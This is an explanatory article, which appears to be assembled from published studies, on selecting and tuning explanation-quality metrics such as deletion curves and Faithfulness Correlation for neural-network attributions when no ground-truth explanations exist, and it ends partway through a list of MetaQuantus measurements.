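# Selecting and tuning explanation-quality metrics for neural networks without ground-truth explanations

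## What an explanation-quality metric computes and why there is no answer key

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns other numbers, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until the scores are right on examples that people have already labeled. Reading the trained weights does not show why a particular photograph got a high score for "bird". Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain such results.

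The most widely studied kind of explanation is the attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. In an image the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the attribution as a heatmap over the picture. A procedure that produces attributions is called an explanation method. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. These methods can produce conflicting heatmaps for the same network and image, so anyone who wants to rely on a heatmap has to choose which method to use.

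Metrics are supposed to settle that choice. A metric takes an explanation, an input and a model and returns a quality score. But metrics conflict too. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compared three explanation methods using two metrics of the same property, and the gradient ranked first under one and last under the other. Most metrics also have hyperparameters, and changing them can reverse a single metric's ranking. Comparing explanation methods therefore requires first choosing a metric and its settings.

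### Six families and several hundred metrics

Researchers often sort metrics into six families, a grouping that Hedström and other colleagues proposed with Quantus, a software library of metrics.

- Faithfulness metrics measure how closely an explanation matches what the model's output depends on, usually by removing features and recording the change in output.
- Robustness metrics measure how far the explanation moves when the input changes a little and the output stays about the same.
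- Localisation metrics measure how much of the attribution falls inside a region that a person has marked, such as a box around the object.
- Randomisation metrics measure how much the explanation changes when a researcher scrambles the model's weights or explains a different class. A large change is the good result.
- Complexity metrics measure whether a few features carry most of the attribution, since people struggle to use an explanation that spreads over everything.
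- Axiomatic metrics measure whether the explanation has some stated formal property, such as completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between a reference input and the real one.

A good score in one family of metrics implies little about scores in the others. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would get a perfect robustness score because the heatmap never changes, but the heatmap would contain no information about the model. Most people who ask whether an explanation is correct are asking about faithfulness, and most of the argument over metrics concerns it.

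In the systematic review *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 400 metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Of these groups, 18 address faithfulness directly and three more do so in part. One group, metrics that remove or alter features in an order taken from the explanation, comes from 75 publications. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many of the metrics they merged differed only in hyperparameters, evaluation set-up or dataset details. Some apparent choices between metrics are therefore choices between settings of one metric. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so in practice a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another explanation.

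### The deletion curve

The best-known faithfulness test is called pixel-flipping or the deletion curve, among other names. If an explanation has found the features that the output depends on, removing those features first should make the output fall fast. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) sets out the general procedure, which runs as follows for a single image.

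1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest and cut the sorted list into $K$ groups of equal size.
2. Overwrite the features in the first group with a replacement value, such as zero or random noise. Run the network on the altered image and record its score for the class under explanation.
3. Overwrite the second group as well, leaving the first group overwritten, and record the score again. Go on until nothing of the original image remains.
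4. Plot the recorded scores against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If $p_i$ is the share removed at step $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the score at that step, the area is the usual sum of trapezoids:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i} \frac{\hat{y}_i + \hat{y}_{i+1}}{2}\,(p_{i+1} - p_i)$$

A lower area is better because it means the score dropped sharply early on. A poor explanation ranks pixels the model hardly uses at the top, so removing them first leaves the score high and makes the area larger.

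*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes the finest-grained version, which overwrites one pixel at each step, from most to least relevant. This requires one run of the network per pixel. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit therefore needs 784 runs and a 224-by-224 photograph needs 50,176, so researchers remove pixels in groups.

An earlier variant runs the test in both directions. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) removes regions in order of relevance, then starts again from the intact image and removes them in the reverse order. In the second run, the model's score should hold steady for a long time and drop only near the end. The quality score is the area between the two curves. According to the paper, this area reflects three things: how good the heatmap is, how good the model's scoring function is, and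 how well the removal step destroys local information without adding spurious structure. To judge the heatmap by this area, a researcher has to hold the other two fixed, and the result still applies only to that model and that way of removing pixels.

The real curves that Wickstrøm and colleagues show for digit images look nothing like the smooth drop in textbook drawings. They also point out that part of any fall may occur because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on, which is a particular problem when choosing the replacement value.

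### Faithfulness Correlation

The second metric that recurs throughout this literature comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Instead of removing features in order, it removes random handfuls and looks at whether the attributions predict the damage. Write $e_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$, $S$ for a set of features of some fixed size, and $x_{S \to \bar{x}}$ for the input with the features in $S$ set to their replacement values. Then

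$$\text{Faithfulness Correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} e_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}})\right)$$

Each random set of features gives two numbers, the total attribution of those features and the drop in output when they are removed. The metric is the correlation between these two numbers across all the sets. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better, unlike the deletion curve, where lower is better.

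The formula covers every set of the chosen size, which is too many to compute. A digit image has more than $10^{51}$ possible sets of 28 pixels. Bhatt and colleagues instead sample some sets at random and acknowledge that this may make the estimate inaccurate. Because the sampling is random, two runs of the metric on the same heatmap can return different scores.

The deletion curve and Faithfulness Correlation are both called faithfulness metrics, but they are sensitive to different parts of an explanation. The deletion curve depends only on the order of the features, so doubling the largest attribution in a heatmap doesn't change the curve, because the same pixel is still removed first. Faithfulness Correlation also depends on the sizes of the attributions, so the same edit can raise or lower the score.

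### What the user has to set

Neither metric is complete until somebody fills in several blanks. Wickstrøm and colleagues list four.

The first is group size, the number of features removed at each step. Small groups take more computation, and changing only one or a few pixels at a time can cause adversarial effects, in which a tiny edit changes the output sharply for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows. Large groups give a coarse curve that makes different explanations hard to tell apart. A common compromise is to set the group size to the image width, which gives 28 steps of 28 pixels for the digits and 224 steps of 224 pixels for the photographs.

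The replacement value is the most debatable setting. Published work uses zeros, Gaussian or uniform noise, blurred copies of the original pixels, and more elaborate fillings. Bhatt and colleagues repeat three suggestions from earlier papers: a reference input for which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, or a filling produced by a trained generative model. These can be very different images. Some choices fail on some data. For example, setting a pixel to zero makes it black, so "removing" a background pixel from a digit image with a black background leaves the image unchanged, and the metric cannot measure how much the model relies on that pixel being black.

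Aggregation turns the recorded outputs into a single score. Two common methods are taking the area under the curve and correlating the outputs with the attributions of the removed groups. Most studies keep removing groups until the whole image is gone, but some stop when the predicted class changes, which avoids the most heavily damaged images but adds another parameter to choose.

Normalisation, the last of the four, puts attributions from different methods on a common scale before scoring. How much it matters depends on the metric. Shifting all of an image's attributions by the same amount, or multiplying them by the same positive number, preserves their order and so doesn't change the deletion curve. It doesn't change Faithfulness Correlation either, as long as every random set has the same size. Taking absolute values can change the order, because a feature with a strongly negative attribution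 moves from the bottom to near the top. Some other faithfulness metrics depend on scale. One is infidelity, discussed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which uses the attributions to predict how much the output will change and averages the squared error of the prediction. Multiplying an accurate attribution by ten makes its infidelity score much worse, even though the heatmap looks the same.

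Researchers choose most of these settings by copying earlier studies. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe the choice as normative, meaning that it rests on the researcher's own judgement, because there is no correct explanation to tune it against. They add that many of the settings depend on the data, so a setting that suits one dataset may not suit another, and scores from the two are not comparable.

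### A model with two features

It would be natural to blame all this on the opacity of neural networks. A model small enough to work out by hand shows that opacity is only part of the trouble. Let the model be

$$f(a, b) = 2a + b$$

and let the input be $a = 1$, $b = 3$, so that the output is 5.

The gradient gives $a$ an attribution of 2 and $b$ an attribution of 1, the rates at which the output changes with each input, so it ranks $a$ first. Input times gradient gives $a$ the value 2 × 1 = 2 and $b$ the value 1 × 3 = 3, so it ranks $b$ first. Which explanation is better?

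The deletion curve here removes one feature per step. When the replacement value is zero for both features, removing $b$ first takes the output from 5 to 2 to 0, and removing $a$ first takes it from 5 to 3 to 0. A lower curve is better, so input times gradient, which ranks $b$ first, scores better than the gradient, which ranks $a$ first. If the replacement value for $b$ is 2 instead, removing $a$ first gives 5, 3, 2 and removing $b$ first gives 5, 4, 2, so the gradient scores better.

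| Replacement values (a, b) | Explanation method | Removed first | Outputs | Area (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation, one feature per set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient | a | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | Input times gradient | b | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 | +1 |
| (0, 2) | Gradient | a | 5, 3, 2 | 3.25 | +1 |
| (0, 2) | Input times gradient | b | 5, 4, 2 | 3.75 | −1 |

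Faithfulness Correlation flips along with the deletion curve. It moves from one end of its range to the other, because two features give only two points to correlate and the result is always an extreme. Group size also matters, since removing both features in a single step makes the two explanations tie, whatever the replacement values.

Both pairs of replacement values can be justified by suggestions in Bhatt and colleagues' list. The first suggestion is to use values that make the model's output exactly zero, which (0, 0) does. The second is to use the mean of the training data, which is (0, 2) if $a$ averages 0 there and $b$ averages 2. Two researchers could therefore follow published advice in good faith and report opposite winners.

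The reversal comes from the replacement value chosen for $b$. In a linear model, removing a feature lowers the output by its weight times the difference between its actual value and its replacement value. For $a$ that is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, and for $b$ it is 3 minus the replacement value. The two are equal when the replacement value for $b$ is 1. Below 1, the explanation that puts $b$ first scores higher, and above 1 the other one does. The word "importance" leaves open what a feature's actual value is compared with, and the user's setting specifies it. The metric therefore measures which explanation agrees with that setting, not a fact about importance that existed before the user chose it.

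Both explanations are also accurate, but they measure different things. The gradient shows that a small change in $a$ moves the output twice as much as an equal change in $b$. Input times gradient shows that $b$ contributes 3 of the 5 units of output, counting from zero.

### The Challenge of Unverifiability

Explanations of a real network cannot be checked against correct ones, a problem Hedström and colleagues call the Challenge of Unverifiability. They compare it with ordinary model testing, where a researcher runs a classifier on images with known labels and counts the errors. To test an explanation method the same way, the researcher would need the correct explanation for each image and would measure how far the method's output is from it. Nobody has those explanations, and people who understood the network well enough to write them down would not need an explanation method.

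The model processes an input, the explanation method uses both to produce an explanation, and the metric then scores that explanation. Hedström and colleagues place inputs and model outputs in verifiable spaces, where a person can check results against labels, and explanations in an unverifiable space. Since the metric takes an explanation as one of its inputs, any uncertainty about the explanation carries over to the score. We cannot check whether a faithfulness score of 0.8 is correct, because we would need to know how faithful the explanation really was.

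This account of why nobody can simply grade the metrics seems right, and later proposals for choosing a metric mostly start from it. But it relies on the idea that a single correct explanation exists and is merely out of reach. Hedström and colleagues remark that true explanation labels require perfect knowledge of the model. In the two-feature case, anyone can know the model perfectly in a few seconds, but no single label follows until someone specifies what "importance" is relative to. Complete access to a network would provide the missing knowledge, but someone would still have to specify this.

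### Human-drawn masks

At least for images, people can supply a candidate answer key by marking the part of the picture that matters. Localisation metrics compare explanations with these marked regions. The Pointing Game, for example, scores 1 if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a marked region and 0 otherwise. The largest of the 41 groups in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 publications, covers comparisons with datasets that come with an answer, either from human annotators or by construction.

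A human-drawn mask, though, records where the object is, or what a person would look at to recognise it, not what the network used. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) describes such checks as comparing attributions with data that someone deems important to the task, which may differ from what matters to the model. If a network has learned to recognise birds by the branches they sit on, a faithful heatmap highlights the branches, which are outside the mask, and so scores lower than an unfaithful heatmap that highlights the bird. This misranking occurs when people most need the explanation, because a network that relies on branches will fail on a bird in flight.

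Judging heatmaps by eye has the same problem. Dembinsky and colleagues describe four possible cases for an image that a network labels as a bird. If the heatmap looks sensible, either the network reasons well and the explanation is faithful, or the network reasons badly and the explanation fails to show it. If the heatmap looks odd, either the network or the explanation is at fault. A person who judges by plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four cases.

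Another weakness of masks is that they are often large. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, the boxes around handwritten digits covered about 35% of the image on average and as much as 64%, so a pixel picked at random would fall inside the box, and count as a hit in the Pointing Game, about one time in three. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a heatmap that always highlights the centre can score well without using the network at all.

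Localisation scores can still be useful. If a researcher has independent evidence that a network relies only on the object, the object's mask is a reasonable stand-in for what the network used. That evidence has to come from how the data or the model was built, not from the hand-drawn mask.

### Reliability and validity

Hedström and colleagues borrow a distinction from measurement theory. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under conditions that should not matter, and valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. They argue that validity cannot be checked without ground-truth explanations. Researchers can still test reliability by holding the explanation method fixed, varying the input or the model by a known amount, and seeing whether the scores behave consistently. Most practical proposals for selecting a metric are tests of this sort.

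Such tests can show that a metric is consistent, but not that it measures explanation quality. A metric that returned 0.7 for every explanation would be perfectly consistent and worthless. A more realistic example is the deletion curve on digit images, with black as the replacement value. Its score is identical on every run because it involves no random sampling, but it always misses whatever the model takes from the black background. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal this fault because it is the same each time.

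Unreliability does count against a metric. If scores swing when nothing relevant has changed, a single score is poor evidence of whatever the metric measures. A reliability test can therefore justify rejecting a metric, or at least distrusting a single score from it, but it cannot by itself justify adopting a metric that passes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that finding out how reliably a metric measures a requirement does not establish that it specifies the requirement appropriately. In the two-feature example, each setting returns the same deletion score every time, yet a different explanation scores best under each.

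## Choosing a metric by its agreement across inputs and with other metrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) proposed judging explanation metrics the way psychologists judge tests of anxiety when they have no record of people's true anxiety levels. Psychologists check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks, and whether different tests of anxiety agree. In the paper's analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each explanation method is a test, each input image is an examiner, and the metric is the marking scheme. This analogy gives three criteria for judging a metric.

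- Agreement across inputs, or inter-rater reliability, means that the metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next.
- Agreement across methods, or inter-method reliability, means that the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Agreement across metrics, or internal consistency, means that two metrics of the same property give similar scores to the same explanations.

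Tomsett and colleagues hold that a valid metric must be reliable, so failing these criteria counts against a metric.

### Krippendorff's alpha

For agreement across methods and across metrics, Tomsett and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Agreement across inputs involves thousands of rankings at once, so they measure it with Krippendorff's alpha:

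$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. A negative value means systematic disagreement.

Suppose a metric ranks three explanation methods on three images like this:

| Explanation method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
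|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Disagreement between two ranks is measured by their squared difference. Comparing each pair of images gives 0, 1 and 1 for Integrated Gradients, the same for the gradient, and three zeros for occlusion. These nine values sum to 4, so their mean, $D_o$, is 4/9, or about 0.44. $D_e$ is the mean squared difference over all 36 pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of method. Those differences sum to 54, so $D_e$ = 1.5 and alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the whole order had been reversed on image 3, instead of just the top two methods being swapped, alpha would be −0.19.

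Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, so one swap among three images only just passes.

### Three metrics on one small network

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and scored explanations for all 10,000 test images. The network classified 86% of them correctly. They compared four explanation methods: the size of the gradient, input times gradient, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. SHAP estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of other features. They also included an edge detector, which should score poorly on a good faithfulness metric because it outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the network.

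Two of the metrics use the average drop in the network's score over the first $L$ pixels removed. This is the deletion curve turned upside down:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. A large drop is good when the most relevant pixels go first, and a small drop is good when the least relevant go first. The remaining metric overwrites one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with that pixel's attribution, using 100 randomly chosen pixels. Tomsett and colleagues ran each metric with two replacement values, the mean of the dataset and random colours. The alphas for the four real explanation methods were:

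| Metric | Dataset mean | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value comes close to 0.65. Adding the edge detector to the ranking raises the highest value to 0.48, because the edge detector ranks similarly on most images.

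The averages over all images also depended on the settings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, input times gradient scored best with the dataset mean as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and input times gradient scored worst. The edge detector scored this well without using the network, even though the test is meant to measure faithfulness to the network.

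Tomsett and colleagues trace this partly to flat areas of colour, to which an edge detector gives low relevance. Overwriting a flat area with the dataset mean destroys little information, so the network's score drops little. Negative attributions also contributed, because input times gradient and SHAP can mark pixels as evidence against the predicted class, and removing the least relevant pixels first starts with those. On most images the network was already almost certain, and these two methods did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where its confidence was 0.8 or lower.

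The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. For the four real explanation methods, the correlation between the one-pixel metric and the metric that removes the most relevant pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Even two versions of the same metric, which removed the same pixels in the same order but replaced them with different values, correlated at only 0.58 to 0.77.

### Agreement that comes from the image

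The criterion of agreement across methods is the hardest of the three to defend. A metric that ignored the heatmap and returned the brightness of the photograph would give every explanation method the same score on each image, so its scores would correlate perfectly across methods. The deletion metric's higher mean correlations (0.47 to 0.67 when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the one-pixel metric) therefore do not by themselves show that it is better.

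On some images, the network's score may fall sharply whenever a few pixels change, so removing pixels in any order produces a large drop. Tomsett and colleagues found that frog images had better metric scores than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse scores when the least relevant were removed first. A larger drop in both cases would produce this pattern, but they leave the cause open.

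The correlation between the two removal orders, which reached 0.77 for SHAP, raises the same suspicion. A good explanation should produce a large drop in one order and a small drop in the other. If this is a correlation of raw scores, images with good scores in one order therefore tend to have bad scores in the other, and the correlation would measure how fragile the images are rather than how well the metrics agree.

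Users can remove pixels from the same image in random order and subtract the resulting drop from every method's score. This takes out much of the image's own effect on the scores without changing how the methods rank on that image. A high correlation before this subtraction is little reason to adopt a metric.

### Reading a low alpha

The low alphas in the table don't rule out a clear winner among explanation methods. Suppose a metric compares only two methods over a very large set of images, and method A scores higher on 80% of them. Two images picked at random give the same ranking 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Chance agreement is 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36, about the highest value in the table. For alpha to reach 0.65, method A would need to score higher on about 90% of images.

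With 10,000 images, an 80% win rate leaves no statistical doubt about which method scores higher overall. As far as the metric is valid, that result can be used to choose one explanation method for the whole dataset, but not to decide whether to trust the heatmap for one patient's scan, because the ranking is reversed on one image in five. Tomsett and colleagues are mostly concerned with decisions about single images, and their warning about these is correct. They also point out that earlier studies reported only the mean score, which hides the variation.

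It matters whether the reversals come from noise in the metric or from real differences between images. To tell these apart, psychologists would test the same person twice. Tomsett and colleagues set this check aside because their explanation methods and their network always return the same result for the same image. But some of their metrics can vary between runs because they use random colours or a random choice of pixels. They suggest that this randomness may explain why alpha fell from 0.37 to 0.13 when they replaced the dataset mean with random colours.

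Running the metric several times on the same images with new random draws shows whether it is noisy. If the rankings change between runs, averaging over more draws should help, and so can changing what the metric removes. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) used Sensitivity-n, a metric with the same formula as Faithfulness Correlation. Because a hundred random sets of pixels cover very little of a large photograph, they divided the image into segments and removed random sets of segments instead. This improved the signal-to-noise ratio on large images.

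If the rankings stay the same on repeated runs but differ between images, more averaging won't help. Different images may suit different explanation methods. A low alpha is then accurate, and the user can compare the methods within each class or type of image. But a repeatable difference can also be an artefact of the replacement value, because a fixed value has the same effect on every run.

### Other networks and other datasets

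Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and present their results as an example of how metrics can be unreliable, not as a general conclusion. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 explanation methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They confirmed that metrics seem to measure different things and found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. They also found that DeepSHAP, which has strong theoretical backing, doesn't always outperform DeepLIFT, the less computationally intensive method it builds on.

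In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues measured how well rankings of explanation methods carry over from one test case to another. They compared eight methods using six network architectures, four datasets and both removal orders, which gave 26 test cases. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

| What changed between two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
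|---|---|
| Network architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Both strong correlations between architectures came from the same pair of networks on the same set of food photographs. Duan and colleagues then tried ROAD, a variant of the deletion test that fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours. ROAD's designers had reported consistent rankings across removal orders, but it produced no strong correlations in four test cases.

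Duan and colleagues also ranked the explanation methods on copies of a network saved after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs of training. Unlike the rankings across architectures, these barely changed, especially among the later copies. If the metric were mostly noise, these rankings would have varied too. The differences between architectures therefore probably reflect real differences in how the networks respond to an explanation method or to having input pixels removed.

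*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the related argument that whether an explanation method passes a check depends on how the method, the network and the task interact, so failing in one setting doesn't show that the method fails in general. For example, in Duan and colleagues' study, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards through the layers, came last on one ImageNet network but did much better on two others. There may be no method that is best in general, in which case no good metric would identify one.

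Duan and colleagues combine the rankings from all 26 cases into a leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they take the share $P$ of cases in which one outranks the other and convert it to log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$. They then give each method a score, chosen to make the differences between scores match these log-odds. Input times gradient scores highest (2.32), followed by Integrated Gradients (2.07), and deconvolution scores lowest (−3.97).

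Inverting the formula converts the gaps between methods into win rates. With natural logarithms, the 0.25 gap between the top two methods means that input times gradient wins about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. The gap between first and last corresponds to a win rate of more than 99%. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence against deconvolution but weak evidence for preferring input times gradient to Integrated Gradients on a new network.

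Duan and colleagues also hope that a wide range of cases will cancel out the bias from removing pixels. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from case to case, but all 26 cases remove pixels, so any error they share stays in the average. A user with a particular network to explain will usually learn more by running the comparison on that network, as both Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues recommend.

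### One name, several formulas

Checking whether two metrics agree requires knowing what each one computes. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues reviewed 17 toolkits containing 86 metric implementations and found that evaluation results from different toolkits are not comparable. The Infidelity metric, for example, appears in four of the toolkits.

Papers also use the same metric name for different formulas. Gevaert and colleagues define Sensitivity-n as a correlation. *DocXEval* (2026), by Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, defines Sensitivity-N as an average squared error, so a lower score is better and the size of the attributions matters. The two studies also define infidelity differently. Gevaert and colleagues rescale the attributions before computing the error, so the scale of the heatmap does not affect the score, but *DocXEval* does not rescale them.

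Scores from separate papers or toolkits therefore can't show that two explanation methods differ. Anyone comparing the methods has to score both with the same code.

### The most recent evidence

Saifullah and colleagues used 17 metrics to compare 13 explanation methods on four networks that read documents. Two of the networks use only the text and its word order, a third also uses the position of the words on the page, and the fourth uses all of this plus the page image. The eight datasets covered sorting documents by type, labelling the words in forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page.

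Their faithfulness metrics agreed with each other much better than the earlier image studies would suggest. Five metrics correlated strongly, including the area over the deletion curve, Faithfulness Correlation and sufficiency, which adds features back to a blank input, most relevant first. Sensitivity-N correlated with other faithfulness metrics at around 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity and infidelity didn't correlate with any of them.

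Measuring sufficiency is similar to removing the least relevant features first, but with the steps in reverse order. Its strong correlation with the ordinary deletion test is therefore surprising, because Duan and colleagues found no strong correlation between removing the least relevant features first and removing the most relevant first in any of nine cases. Differences between the studies could explain this. Saifullah and colleagues removed whole words and image patches instead of single pixels, and they pooled rankings over many networks and datasets.

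Including plainly bad explanation methods could also raise the correlation between metrics, because every metric may rank those methods last even when the metrics disagree about the good ones. The edge detector had a similar effect on alpha in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. A practitioner choosing among three strong candidates should compute agreement over only those three.

Saifullah and colleagues also tested whether each metric distinguished between the explanation methods. They first ran a Friedman test, which checks whether all the methods could be performing equally well. When the test rejected this possibility, they compared the methods in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons. Many differences in rank were not statistically significant. Under monotonicity and infidelity, all or nearly all of the 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable.

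Monotonicity adds features back from least to most relevant and returns 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise. Saifullah and colleagues added 1% of the features at a time, so a single small dip in about a hundred steps gives a score of 0, and nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity gave almost identical raw scores to 11 of the methods. The missing scale factor may have contributed, because when attributions predict only tiny changes in the output, the squared error is about the same for any heatmap.

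Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unsuitable for their setting, and a study like theirs can't support a stronger conclusion. A metric that can't separate the candidates is no help in choosing between them, but it may still work elsewhere, for example with fewer steps or a tolerance for small dips.

### Disagreement by design and agreement by construction

Two metrics that are both stable on repeated runs but disagree with each other may be measuring different qualities. Gevaert and colleagues sort metrics by the part of the heatmap they test. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests the top of the ranking, removing the least relevant first tests the bottom, and Sensitivity-n tests the whole heatmap. An explanation can find the five most important regions and still order the rest badly, so low correlation is no reason to reject either metric. The user has to decide which part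 matters, which is the top if they will look only at the brightest regions, or the bottom if they want to know which parts of an image they can safely ignore.

The complexity metrics in Saifullah and colleagues' study follow the same pattern. Three of them measure only how the attributions spread over the features, and they correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, effective complexity, measures how the output changes when features are removed, and it had almost no correlation with the other three. Averaging all four into one complexity score would mix two different quantities.

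Some strong agreement between metrics results from how they are calculated. Gevaert and colleagues note that when the test runs over the whole image, inserting the most relevant pixels first gives the same score as deleting the least relevant first, so the two metrics would correlate perfectly even if both were worthless. Saifullah and colleagues also use the area between the two removal curves, which will tend to correlate with any metric that uses one of those curves.

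Metrics can also agree because they share a setting. Saifullah and colleagues used the same feature groups and replacement values for all the metrics that remove whole groups and for the explanation methods that need these settings. Feature ablation, one of those methods, replaces each group in turn and records the change in output as its attribution. The faithfulness estimation metric also replaces each group in turn, then correlates the change in output with the attribution. Feature ablation should therefore score almost perfectly on this metric whatever the network is doing, and it was among the clear leaders. Occlusion, which the study ranks as the most faithful method overall, works in nearly the same way with a sliding window. It may well deserve that rank, but several metrics that replace features with the same values don't provide independent evidence for it.

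A better test of agreement would vary what the metrics have in common. If the same explanation method ranks first with different replacement values, with both removal orders and with a metric that doesn't remove features, its lead is less likely to come from a shared artefact. If it ranks first with only one replacement value, the metrics that agree under that value should count as one piece of evidence.

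Even when there is agreement about the ranking, highly ranked methods can give conflicting explanations. In Saifullah and colleagues' study, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and raw attention, which uses the network's internal weighting of its inputs, all ranked among the four best methods for faithfulness. For one network that sorts scanned documents, the researchers measured how much of each method's top 10% of features came from the page image. The share was 18% for Integrated Gradients, 59% for occlusion and 83% for raw attention. Integrated Gradients therefore suggests that the network relies mostly on the text, while the other two methods suggest that it relies mostly on the page image.

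## Choosing a metric by its response to small and to destructive changes

The agreement tests in the previous section leave the images and the network unchanged. Hedström and colleagues alter them and check how a metric's scores respond. The scores should stay about the same when the alteration is too small to affect the network's prediction, and get worse when it is large enough to change the prediction. Their software package, MetaQuantus, runs these tests.

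The tests need no correct explanations, because checking whether the predicted class has changed is enough to tell whether a disturbance was small or destructive.

### Minor and disruptive changes

Write $\hat{y}$ for the network's prediction before a disturbance and $y'$ for its prediction afterwards. The disturbance is minor if

$$\|\hat{y} - y'\| \le \epsilon$$

for some small threshold $\epsilon$, and disruptive if the difference is larger. For a classifier, this means that the predicted class either stays the same or changes. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a price, someone would have to choose the threshold, and Hedström and colleagues leave that to later work.

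MetaQuantus can disturb either the image or the network.

- The input test adds a random number to every pixel. For a minor change, the numbers lie between −0.001 and 0.001. For a disruptive change, they lie between 0 and 1.
- The model test multiplies every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. The spread is 0.001 for a minor change and 2.0 for a disruptive one, which reverses the sign of roughly a quarter or more of the weights.

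These noise levels are examples, and a user has to adjust them until they meet the definitions for their dataset and network. In principle, a user could also disturb the image and the weights together, but Hedström and colleagues did not try this.

After each disturbance, MetaQuantus computes a new heatmap and scores it. The heatmap explains the class the network originally predicted, even if the disturbance changed the prediction.

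### Four measurements and one combined score

Suppose a metric scores an explanation method on $N$ images, which gives a list of scores $\hat{q}$. Disturbing the images or the network $K$ times gives $K$ more lists, $q'_1$ to $q'_K$. Intra-consistency compares the original list with each of the others:

$$\text{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat{q}, q'_k)$$

Here $d$ is the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures whether the rises and falls in individual images' scores balance out. A p-value near 1 means they balance well, and one near 0 means the scores moved mostly in one direction. Since scores should move after a disruptive change, Hedström and colleagues use 1 − IAC for those changes.

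Inter-consistency involves several explanation methods. Each of the $L$ methods faces one check on each of the $N$ images, and inter-consistency is the share of these checks that the methods pass:

$$\text{IEC} = \frac{\text{number of checks passed}}{NL}$$

After a minor change, a method passes if it keeps its rank among the methods on that image. After a disruptive change, it passes if its score is worse than before. Both checks use scores averaged over the $K$ repeats.

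Hedström and colleagues decided against also checking whether a disruptive change alters the ranking, because all the explanation methods could get worse by the same amount. The order would then stay the same even under a perfect metric.

The tests therefore produce four numbers, each between 0 and 1, with higher being better:

- score stability, the mean p-value after minor changes
- rank stability, the share of ranks kept after minor changes
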